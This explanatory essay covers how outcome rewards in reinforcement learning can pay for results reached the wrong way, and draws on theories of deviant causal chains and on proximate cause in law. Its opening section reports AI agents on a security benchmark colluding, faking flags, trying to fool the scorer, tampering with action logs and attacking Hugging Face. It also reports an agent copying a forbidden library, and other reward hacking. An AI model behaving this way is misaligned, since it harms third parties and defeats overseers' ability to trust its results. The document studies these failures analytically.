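# Rewarding outcomes only when the agent brings them about in the intended way

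## How a reward can pay for a result that came about in the wrong way

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. A program or a person gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Very often the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the software passes its tests or the answer matches the key. An *outcome reward* of this kind is easy to compute, but it ignores how the result came about. A result reached by the method the designer had in mind gets the same reward as one reached by luck, by cheating, or by a mistake that happened to come out right. Philosophers and judges have long argued over a related question, when a result counts as somebody's doing, and several training methods now try to build something like their tests for this into the reward.

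### A case from July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an AI agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to reach a secret string, the "flag". Under the rule published in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), reaching the flag is necessary for success but not sufficient. A second AI system also reads the record of the agent's actions and judges whether the agent used the intended flaw or some unrelated shortcut.

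Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, many agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours the group could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not expect a correct flag to be enough, because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would check how they got it. They called such a scorer "causal". They then put much of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to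 look for clues.

OpenAI's setup never ran the check. A correct flag would have passed, however the agent came by it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR's reading, that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, seems to fit better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The two accounts agree on the role of the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

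This was an evaluation, so the scores weren't used in training. When the same thing happens in training, it changes the model. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it into its submission and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the copying.

This is usually called *reward hacking*, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define in *MONA* as getting a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. It is common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports specification gaming, a near-synonym, in every frontier model tested, using a suite of eight settings that included non-coding tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard repair tasks in an environment that had no network access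 and did not contain the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answers. The experiment cannot establish that alone because it observed only finished models, but the explanation is consistent with OpenAI's finding that cheating rose over the training runs behind the July models.

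### How rewarded behaviour becomes more likely

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: state, action, reward, next state and so on to the end. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*. The aim, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it for newcomers, is the largest reward over the long term, which may mean accepting less now. Since both the policy and the environment involve chance, training aims at the average, or *expected return*:

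J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows how a reward changes behaviour. After each attempt it adjusts the policy's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R is the return of this attempt and b is the average return so far. The sum on the right is a direction of change: it points towards parameters under which the actions just taken would have been more probable. The bracket on the left sets how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards. Take a robot that succeeds in 30% of its attempts and earns 1 for each success. A success gives a bracket of 0.7, so every action in that attempt becomes somewhat more likely. A failure gives −0.3, and every action becomes somewhat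 less likely. A pointless twitch of the arm in a successful attempt gets the same weight as the decisive shove. More refined methods distribute the credit more carefully, but with an outcome reward they all start from the same single number.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

To say precisely how a result came about, researchers use *structural causal models*, a framework that owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model lists some variables, gives an equation for how each depends on the others, and leaves the rest to random background factors. Three variables are enough for a small one. Let P be 1 if a robot pushes a block and 0 if it does not. Let T be 1 if the floor happens to tilt, which is true in 10% of attempts and has nothing to do with what the robot does. Let B be 1 if the block ends up on a marked square. Suppose that either a push or a tilt is enough to get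 it there:

B = max(P, T)

An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Forcing P = 0 puts the block on the square in 10% of attempts, and forcing P = 1 puts it there every time, so in general pushing makes the block more likely to end up on the square.

A *counterfactual* concerns one particular attempt. Suppose the robot pushed, the block arrived, and a spirit level showed that the floor was tilted. To find out whether the block would have arrived without the push, we first use the evidence to fix the background factors of this attempt, which gives T = 1. We then set P to 0 and recalculate B with T unchanged. This gives B = 1, so the block would have arrived anyway. Pushing raises the chance of success from 10% to 100%, but here it made no difference to where the block ended up. Without the spirit level, the best available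 answer would have been a 10% chance that the block would have arrived without the push. Repeated trials can measure the effect of an intervention, but a counterfactual also requires the equations and some knowledge of the background factors of that attempt.

### The five runs

Suppose the robot must put the block on a marked square, and it receives a reward of 1 when a camera watching the square registers success. Real training tasks are much like this. FetchPush, a standard simulated version, counts the block as having arrived when it lies within 5 centimetres of the target, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Here are five ways an attempt can earn the reward.

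| Run | What happens | Block on the square? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended push | The robot pushes the block onto the square. | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Idle luck | The robot does nothing. The floor is tilted and the block slides there. | Yes | 1 |
| 3. Fluke | The robot's arm slips and knocks a shelf. A box falls off and shoves the block onto the square. | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Blocked camera | The robot obstructs the camera, which then falsely reports success. | No | 1 |
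| 5. Cancelling errors | The robot makes two errors in computing the position. They cancel, and it pushes the block to the right place. | Yes | 1 |

The reward depends only on the camera's report, and the camera reports success in all five runs, so the agent gets the same reward in each. Raising the reward or adding a penalty for failure would not change this. A camera that nobody could fool would help in the run with the blocked camera, where the block is actually somewhere else. The agent would still be rewarded for the idle luck, the fluke and the cancelling errors, because in those runs the block is exactly where the designer wanted it.

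### Luck, unintended routes and unsound methods

Three different faults are at work in runs 2 to 5, and they do different damage.

*Luck* means that the result depended on circumstances the agent neither controlled nor took into account. The idle robot succeeds by luck alone. For a learning algorithm, luck is mostly noise. If idling succeeds in 10% of attempts and pushing in 80%, the robot still learns to push after enough attempts, only more slowly than it would have without the lucky successes. Early in training, though, a robot that has barely learned to move its arm might succeed with only 2% of its pushes, so idling has the higher expected return. Training can then settle on idling, and the robot gets no more practice at pushing.

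An *unintended route* is a way of getting the reward that the designer would reject on understanding it. Obstructing the camera is an example, and more data does not prevent it. If obstruction works every time and pushing works 80% of the time, their expected returns are 1 and 0.8, so a better training algorithm will learn to obstruct sooner and more reliably. Farquhar and colleagues built a small simulated world with this structure, in which an agent moves blocks under a camera. They wanted the agent to score with one block, but it could hack the reward by blocking the camera and scoring twice. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar, earlier case that was unplanned, in which a simulated hand trained on the judgments of people watching it learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

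The fluke with the shelf belongs under both headings. As a single event it is luck. But if the box falls the same way whenever something hits the shelf, the reward will make the robot more likely to hit the shelf, and after enough training this accident will become its usual way of moving blocks.

"Unintended" has to mean more than "unforeseen", or it would include every good solution the designer hadn't thought of. Krakovna and colleagues compare the block-moving tricks with Move 37, the play by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place both on one spectrum and admit they have no objective way to tell them apart. OpenAI reports the same difficulty in practice, because hidden efficiencies and shortcuts are often what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. The definition of reward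 hacking avoids this problem because it relies on what the designer would think on understanding the behaviour. That seems right as a definition, but it doesn't help much with computing a reward.

An *unsound method* gets the right result from reasoning that does not support it. For example, the robot might overestimate every distance by 20% and then subtract 10 centimetres to correct for an offset that does not exist. When the square is 50 centimetres away, it computes 1.2 × 50 − 10 = 50 and places the block correctly. When the square is 80 centimetres away, it computes 86, which is outside a 5-centimetre tolerance. Any square between 25 and 75 centimetres away still passes, so a designer who varied the task a little would not notice the problem, which would cause damage only later, when conditions changed.

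In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in software by giving coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible tests exercised each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed essentially all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden tests, especially for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues interpret this gap as reward hacking. Some of it may instead come from ordinary bugs, since a program written without any attempt to game the tests can handle each feature alone and still fail when features are combined. The pass rates can't distinguish reward hacking from such bugs.

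A flawless reward does not remove the problem either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which the specification was correct but the trained system still learned a goal that worked well in training and badly in new situations. The training reward looks perfect both for these systems, which competently pursue the wrong goal, and for the robot with the cancelling errors, which pursues the right goal by a bad calculation.

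### What else the reward would have to depend on

If C alone cannot distinguish the intended push from the other four runs, the reward must also depend on something else, say X. What X should be differs from run to run.

For the idle luck, X could be a counterfactual test of whether the block would have arrived whatever the robot did. That test doesn't rule out the fluke, because the block would have stayed put if the arm hadn't slipped, so the robot's movement did make the difference. The fault lies in the route from the arm to the block, and perhaps in how that route compares with anything the robot was trying to do. Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain. The blocked camera also passes the counterfactual test, since without the obstruction there would have been no report of success. In that case X has to depend on whether the robot's effect on the reward bypassed the block,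 which is what formal models of reward tampering deal with. The cancelling errors are even harder to catch, because a film of that run would look the same as a film of the intended push. The difference is inside the computation, and finding it means either inspecting the intermediate steps, as process supervision does, or moving the square far enough for the errors to show.

Whatever X is, some instrument has to record it, and an agent that can influence the instrument can make it record a false result, as with the blocked camera. The July agents expected their route to be checked, and METR found that at least 20% of those in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% faked some entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors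 ultimately read.

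## What philosophers mean by causing a result in the right way

In the fluke, the robot did cause the success, but in the wrong way. Philosophers of action had the same problem with cases about people, because under perhaps the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, some results qualified as intentional even though nobody would say the person had brought them about intentionally.

### The causal theory and its counterexamples

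A person's arm can go up because she raises it, or because somebody tickles her in her sleep. According to the *causal theory of action*, the difference is what caused the movement. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form. He held that a movement is an intentional action if a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, gives the person a reason for the movement and also causes it.

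The causal theory of action requires causation because people can have reasons they don't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes Larry, who goes to Gus the barber for a haircut. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed he could get one there. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but the haircut was his actual reason because only that desire caused him to go. In its general form, the theory holds that a movement B is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states S₁, …, Sₙ cause B. Davidson began with beliefs and desires, and later versions usually add intentions.

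This formula requires a causal path from the mental states to the movement, but it allows any such path. *Freedom to Act* (Davidson, 1973) describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go.

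Davidson takes a second case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Geert Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, a detailed study of the problem, includes an older case from Roderick Chisholm. A nephew who wants to kill his uncle is driving recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

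Each of these men had a belief and a desire that helped to cause the result he wanted, but none of them brought it about intentionally. Davidson responded by requiring that the belief and desire cause the action "in the right way", though he admitted that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

*Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul, 2011) gives a simple recipe for producing more such cases. An intention causes an involuntary bodily response, and that response happens to be exactly what the person intended. In Harry Frankfurt's example, which the paper retells, a criminal at a party intends to spill his martini to alert his accomplices. The intention makes him anxious, his hand trembles, and the drink spills. Because he has a fully formed intention, adding intentions to the formula does not remove the problem.

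### Where a chain can go wrong

Philosophers sort the cases by where the causal chain goes astray. In *basic deviance* it goes astray between the intention and the bodily movement, as with the climber. In *non-basic deviance* the movement comes about normally, and the chain goes astray between the movement and its result, as with the pigs. Keil, who takes these names from John Bishop, thinks the distinction marks whether the person did anything intentionally. The climber did nothing, because his hands simply opened. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at someone before the chain went astray. Keil counts the reckless driver as a case of non-basic deviance too.

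The two kinds of case differ in whether the detour starts before or after the agent acts, not in whether it runs inside or outside the body. Ralf Stoecker describes a clumsy man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that in fact does nothing. He hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and vomiting cures the nausea. The detour runs entirely inside his body, but it starts after he has acted, so this is the same kind of case as the pigs example.

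*Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (Mele, 1987) presents a case that fits neither description. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test, and he circles letters on the question sheet to copy to the answer sheet later. For question 45 he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is printed next to the letter *a*. His pencil slips and he circles *b*, which happens to be correct. Later he copies the circled *b* to the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer, and he does.

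Something goes wrong before Fred forms the intention on which he acts, and it leaves him with a mistaken belief about what his circle stands for. The steps from that intention to his hand's movement, and from the movement to the mark on the paper, are normal. Mele calls this *tertiary waywardness*.

Of the human examples, Fred's is the most similar to the robot with the cancelling errors. Each makes two mistakes that happen to offset each other, then carries out the resulting intention flawlessly. The fluke combines the other two kinds, since the arm slips (a fault between aim and movement) and the falling box then does the pushing (a detour between movement and result).

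### Following the agent's plan

The obvious objection is that the nephew didn't mean to kill his uncle that way. Jerome Shaffer turned this into the condition that, when an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if he also brings about the means intentionally. The nephew did not run over a pedestrian as a means of killing his uncle, so by this condition he did not kill him intentionally.

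David Armstrong had a similar idea, which Davidson applies to the gunman. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, and that the bullet would fly into the victim's body and kill him. The actual events have to follow that pattern, at least roughly, but they do so only as far as the bullet's flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the usual answer to non-basic deviance is to appeal to the agent's plan.

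Most of the difficulty lies in the word "roughly". Keil objects that almost nothing happens exactly as planned, so requiring an exact match with the plan would leave hardly any intentional actions. In an example he borrows from Carl Ginet, a footballer kicks the ball hard at the goal, and it goes in after the goalkeeper deflects it slightly. The footballer surely scored intentionally, although his plan didn't include the goalkeeper's touch. Ginet's own limit is that the agent must not be too lucky, which is plausible but hard to apply.

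Christoph Lumer offers a more definite test. He asks whether the agent, had he known about the complication beforehand, would have acted in the same way or tried another. The footballer would arguably have taken the same shot. This test is an improvement because it depends on whether the deviation mattered to the agent rather than on how far events strayed.

Plan-matching has more trouble with Fred. Mele supposes that Fred's plan for question 45 was to provide the correct answer by filling in the space under *b*, and Fred followed that plan exactly. We could attribute a more detailed plan to him, such as copying over the letter next to his favoured word, and then he would have departed from it. But Fred need not have had the more detailed plan in mind when he filled in the space. Whether he passes the plan-matching test therefore depends on how detailed a plan we attribute to him.

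### Leaving "normal" to science

One answer is that the right way is just the normal way, and that physiologists can find out what that is. Alvin Goldman took this view, arguing that a complete account of how wants and beliefs lead to action would need a great deal of neurophysiology, which it is unfair to demand from a philosopher. This strategy is called "Gricean deference" because Paul Grice had made a similar proposal about perception.

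Keil replies that nature has no right and wrong ways of bringing things about. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from the main effect in that nobody wanted them, and no physical property corresponds to that difference. Physiologists could look for something that all deviant chains have in common only after somebody had sorted the chains into deviant and normal ones, and that sorting has to use the vocabulary of intentions.

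Defenders of deference have tried to say what the physical fault might be. Armstrong compared the climber with a computer whose internal processes have become disorganised. The comparison fits the climber poorly, because his deliberation works perfectly until his nerves give way. In later work Alfred Mele located the fault in the control of the muscles. He imagined beings whose motor system shuts down whenever something foreign interferes with the normal guidance of a movement. An unnerved climber of this sort would never perform the action of dropping his partner. Mele left open whether humans work like that.

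If they do, Keil concedes, basic deviance may turn out to be a tidy physiological category after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more recent work that attributes deviance to a lack of attention (Wayne Wu, 2016), to failures in the fine-grained intentions that steer the muscles (Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie, 2019) and to failures in the pathways behind flexible agency (Joshua Shepherd, 2021). These proposals are better than an unexplained appeal to normality, but they seem to apply mainly to the climber. The gunman's brain and muscles worked as they should, and the deviance in his case came from the pigs.

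### Allowing no gap

Myles Brand tried to rule out deviance by proposing that a bodily movement counts as an action only if a mental event causes it immediately, meaning that nothing comes between the mental event and the start of the physiological chain. In the climber's case, an attack of nerves comes between them, so his letting go is not an action. Brand relied on plans to handle deviance later in the chain.

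Keil thinks this excludes far too much, because people act intentionally even though there is normally some gap in space and time between an intention and the movement it produces. Brand needs to say what must not happen in that gap, which is the original problem again. Bishop had the more basic worry that an immediate cause may make no more sense than two adjacent points on a continuous line, where there is always another point between any two.

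Fred also meets this condition. As Mele points out, if actions of this kind have immediate psychological causes at all, there is no reason to think Fred's lacks one.

### Guidance

The repairs so far mostly concern what came before the movement, and Frankfurt thought this focus was the mistake. He distinguished action from mere movement by whether the person guides it as it happens. John Searle likewise required the content of the intention to stay effective throughout the movement. The climber's wish caused his fingers to open, but he did not guide them as they opened.

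Keil objects that once the bullet has left the gun, the gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective, whether pigs intervene or the bullet flies straight to its target. If guidance must continue until the result arrives, nobody ever shoots anyone intentionally. But if guidance can stop when the bodily movement ends, requiring it does not rule out the case with the pigs. Keil adds that "control" is close to the notion the causal theory is meant to explain, so defenders of the theory cannot use it without explaining it.

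An engineer's definition of control might meet that last point. *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed* (Adams, 1989) describes a feedback loop in which a person intends to do A, compares new information from his movements with that intention, and makes corrections accordingly. The movements that result in A must depend on this process, and the loop must stay unbroken until his own part in the action is over. Keil counts this among the answers that rely on the notion of an agent's control without analysing it. That seems a little harsh, since anyone who builds a robot arm can build a loop that compares a position with a target, though "his own part in the action" still needs a definition.

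Here Adams applies this model from his earlier work to Fred. Mele holds that Fred passes the guidance test because his intention to fill in *b* guided his hand as it filled in *b*. Adams thinks the loop broke earlier, when Fred failed in his goal of circling the letter next to "bee". Fred took in the false information that he had succeeded, so he did not correct the mistake.

The disagreement is about which goal to compare the movement with. Adams's choice gives the verdict everyone wants, but it requires knowing the agent's earlier goals as well as the one he is acting on. Adams grants for the sake of argument that Mele could stipulate that Fred forgets his earlier plan, but maintains that the broken loop still explains the case.

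### Sensitivity to what the agent intended

According to Christopher Peacocke and Bishop, in a normal action a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber's hands lack this sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers different circumstances. The climber would not have released the rope differently if it had been stickier, or behaved differently if he had realised that a safety latch attached it to his hips.

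The idea applies to results as well as movements. If the gunman had aimed at someone on the other side of the field, the noise might well have startled the same pigs, and they might have trampled the same man.

Keil objects to using sensitivity to complete Davidson's definition for two reasons. First, Davidson's theory treats causation as a relation between particular events, however one describes them, whereas sensitivity also depends on what would have happened under other intentions. Second, sensitivity requires knowledge that the agent does not have when he deliberates. These objections matter much less to an outsider who only wants to sort cases and may be able to try out the alternatives.

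Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* (2009) that no general criterion is necessary, because each type of action has its own standard. It is crucial that the climber controls his hands, but when someone kicks a ball, not every movement of the leg has to respond to a wish for the leg to move in just that way. A sensitivity test therefore has to specify which features of the behaviour should vary with the intention, and these features may differ from task to task.

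### Success because of competence

Ernest Sosa came to the question from the theory of knowledge. He begins with an archer's shot, which is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. He first applied this to belief, treating a kind of knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's competence, and later applied it to perception and intentional action.

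A performance can be both accurate and adroit without being apt. In Sosa's best-known illustration, a skilled archer shoots well, one gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot was skilful and the arrow hits the target, but it hits because of the gusts.

The weak point is the word "because", which seems to stand in for "in the right way". An archer's record over a thousand shots shows how competent she is, but not whether a particular hit came from her competence or from the wind. Markus Schlosser's *Notes to Agency* mentions his related proposal that a causal chain is normal when it manifests the right kinds of dispositions, but the same question arises about "manifests". Appealing to competence still helps somewhat, because one can measure competence by repeated trials, and the other repairs all concern only the single attempt, not what the agent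 can reliably do.

### Why the clause may be impossible to spell out

Davidson expected all such attempts to fail. If somebody listed conditions that excluded every wrong chain, the result would be a law that whenever these conditions hold, there is an intentional action of a certain kind. He believed there were no strict laws connecting the mental with the physical. He wrote that the word "cause" is "a cloak for ignorance", which we need only while we lack accurate laws.

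Keil defends this pessimism with an argument about plans that does not depend on Davidson's views about laws. The world is far more detailed than anyone's idea of it. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one. A plan to shoot somebody likewise leaves details open, and what happens will settle them one way or another. The gunman had not noticed the pigs, so he had no intention of avoiding them. The climber had no expectations about what might make him lose his grip. We can't point to any element of either plan that the odd route departed from. The details of a normal killing would also have gone beyond the plan.

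This affects which cases look hardest. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve the problem of the pigs, but he thought the climber's problem was insurmountable. Keil thinks the pigs are the harder case, because physiology might one day describe what went wrong in the climber, while the pigs did nothing physically abnormal.

Keil's own answer is that an odd route departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention *as the agent specifies it afterwards*. Beforehand, the gunman can say only that he will have killed intentionally if everything goes normally. Afterwards, he knows what happened, so he can replace this vague condition with the definite statement that the killing was unintentional because the pigs intruded. Keil insists that this makes the original intention more specific without revising it.

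Keil argues that, insincerity aside, the gunman cannot answer however he likes after the killing, because his honest answer already had a basis before the act. Only finding out about the complication has to come afterwards. If a being with foreknowledge had asked him about the pigs while he was deliberating, his state of mind at the time would have fixed his reply. Keil adopts Lumer's question of whether knowing about the complication would have changed what the agent did. An odd causal route, such as a fatal shot bouncing off a rock, is deviant even if nobody ever discovers it.

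Lumer's question is awkward to apply if the gunman cares only that his victim dies. He might well have fired even if told that his bullet would miss and the pigs would kill the man instead. But that hardly means he killed the man intentionally when he knew nothing about the pigs. Keil considers an intention to bring about a result by whatever incident helps, but doubts that anyone has one, because it would blur the line between what we do and what happens to us. An outcome reward, however, depends only on whether the result occurs, whatever incident brings it about.

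Keil thinks his answer counts against the causal theory, since a judgment made after the act cannot be among its causes. Some philosophers have abandoned the theory. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that an agent's practical knowledge of what she is doing makes her action intentional, and some of them claim that deviance then cannot arise. Paul argues that their view has its own kind of mismatch between thought and action, which the causal theory is well placed to handle. Neither side has an agreed solution.

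### What someone paying for results would have to know

A person who rewards results needs a test she can apply once the attempt is over, not a definition of action, so Keil's complaint about judgments that come too late does not affect her. Each repair would require her to have different information and would lead to different verdicts on the two runs.

| Repair | Information needed | Run 3: fluke | Run 5: cancelling errors |
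|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | A plan recorded beforehand, and the actual route | Fails | Passes, unless the plan covers the calculation |
| Defer to science | An account of how the machinery normally works | Fails because of the slip | Passes |
| Allow no gap | A timed trace from command to movement | Fails because of the slip | Passes |
| Guidance | A log of sensing and correction | Fails | Passes for Mele, probably fails for Adams |
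| Sensitivity | Reruns with a different aim | Fails | Passes for nearby squares, fails for distant ones |
| Competence | A record of success in varied conditions, and a reason to credit this success to it | Fails | Doubtful |
| Verdict afterwards | The whole route, and an honest judge | Fails | Fails, if the judge learns of the errors |

The fluke fails in every row, but in some rows only because the arm slipped. Suppose instead that the arm moved exactly as the robot commanded and struck a shelf the robot had not noticed. The machinery worked normally, there was no gap, and feedback guided the arm to the end of its movement. The only remaining objections are that the plan did not include a falling box, and that the box would probably have landed in the same place if the robot had been aiming elsewhere. A vague plan would weaken the first objection. "Move the arm so that the block reaches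 the square" also fits what happened with the shelf and the box, and an agent rewarded for matching its plan has a reason to write plans that vague.

The run with cancelling errors passes more often because the errors come before the intention that moves the arm. The robot intends to push the block 50 centimetres and does so with full control. This run would fail only if someone checked the calculation or reran the task with a distant square. It is unclear whether the run passes on competence, because the faulty method works over a fair range of distances, which one could call a limited skill.

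All these accounts compare events with what the agent intended, but the person giving the reward cares about what she herself intended, which can be completely different. A robot that plans to block the camera, and does so with a steady, practised movement, has followed its plan and guided its arm throughout. It fails only if the designer judges the result afterwards.

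## How courts decide whether a cause is close enough

Courts often face cases like that of the gunman and the wild pigs, but they can't leave the question open as Davidson did, because they must decide whether someone is liable or guilty. Judges in common-law countries therefore consider causation in two stages. They first ask whether the act made any difference to the result. If it did, they ask whether it was a *proximate cause*, meaning one connected to the harm closely enough, and in the right way, for liability to follow.

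### The but-for test

At the first stage, courts usually apply the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of a result if the result would not have occurred without it. This is the counterfactual from the example of the push and the tilted floor.

The US Supreme Court required this test in a case about a federal law that raises the penalty for dealing a drug when somebody dies from using it. The Court held that the higher penalty applies only if the victim would have lived without the drug, at least where the drug was not enough to kill by itself. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). The government had wanted a looser test, under which any contribution to the death would be enough. In a passage quoted by the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2014), the Court objected that the looser test left unclear whether the drug must have made death 50 percent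 more likely, or 15, or 5.

The exception for a drug that could kill by itself reflects a known gap in the but-for test. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause. American courts usually let the owner recover damages anyway from whoever carelessly lit one of them. The test is too strict in such cases, though far more often it counts too many things as causes.

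H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of an open law casebook, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a Porsche in a car park. The Porsche's owner, a trauma surgeon, has to wait for a taxi, so an inexperienced intern treats her patient, and the patient dies. The driver should obviously pay for the car. But the collision is also a but-for cause of the worse treatment, and perhaps of the death and the widow's loss, and the but-for test sets no limit on how many of these harms the driver is liable for.

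In *Paroline v. United States*, the Supreme Court had to determine how much a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse owed the victim. In the part of his opinion reprinted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, Kennedy (2014) wrote that the requirement of proximate cause, which is the second stage, excludes liability where the link is so thin that the consequence is "more aptly described as mere fortuity". The Court had more trouble with the first stage, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2014) explains in a note, because the man owed compensation only for losses that resulted from his own offence, and other people had traded the images too.

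"Mere fortuity" describes well what is wrong with the fluke, in which a falling box pushes the robot's block onto the square. But the phrase doesn't give courts a test for whether a cause is close enough, and they have tried several.

### Foreseeable harm

The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928). In Cardozo's account, two guards were helping a man onto a moving train, one pulling and one pushing, when he dropped a small parcel wrapped in newspaper. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railway and lost in New York's highest court by four votes to three.

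Cardozo reasoned that nothing about the parcel would have warned even the most cautious person that dropping it could hurt somebody so far away. He thought the guards had not been careless *towards the plaintiff* at all, so there was no wrong whose consequences a court might trace. He therefore considered the law of causation "foreign to the case before us", though lawyers often cite the case as authority for limiting proximate cause to foreseeable harm.

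The dissenting judge, William Andrews, treated the case as one of proximate cause. He argued that carelessness that endangers anyone is a wrong to everyone it actually injures, but that courts stop tracing the consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice. He wrote, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He would have upheld the verdict for Mrs Palsgraf because, once there was an explosion, an injury to somebody standing perhaps 25 or 30 feet away was easy to predict.

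Both judges relied on what a sensible person would foresee, and they disagreed partly because they looked ahead from different moments. The injury was a bizarre consequence of dropping a parcel but an ordinary consequence of an explosion, so the foreseeability test has no definite answer until someone chooses the starting moment.

In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (Simonds, 1961), the Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, asked whether the consequences themselves were foreseeable. The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where men were welding. Their manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn in the open and let them carry on. Two days after the spill, molten metal from the wharf ignited cotton waste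 floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under an earlier English decision, *Polemis* (1921), that finding would not have helped the company. There, dockers dropped a board into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court made their employers pay for everything that followed "directly", foreseeable or not.

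The Privy Council rejected *Polemis* and held that a careless person is responsible only for damage of a *kind* that a reasonable person should have foreseen. Simonds objected to judging by hindsight, writing that "after the event even a fool is wise." The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was foreseeable, but that did not make the company liable for the fire.

The test limits liability by the kind of harm and who suffers it, far more than by how the harm comes about. Cardozo accepted that a person who launches a destructive force can be liable even if the force takes an unexpected path. This suits the aim of compensating victims, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who cares mainly about how an outcome comes about.

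### Harm from the risk that made the act wrong

A more recent rule, Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, takes more account of how the harm came about. It limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (legally wrongful). The *Restatement* is a summary of American law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

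In *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, Zipursky repeats the classic example of a father who gives his child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot. Giving her the gun was careless, and the foot would not have been hurt otherwise. But the father is not liable, because giving her the gun was careless due to the danger that she would fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky points out that a foreseeability test would make the father liable, since anybody can foresee that a child might drop something heavy.

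To apply the rule, a court has to know why the conduct was careless in the first place. American law answers this roughly with a formula due to the judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. The *Restatement* adds that P and L are the likelihood and severity a reasonable person would have foreseen. Under section 29, the court looks at the dangers that could have gone into P × L and checks whether the actual harm is one of them.

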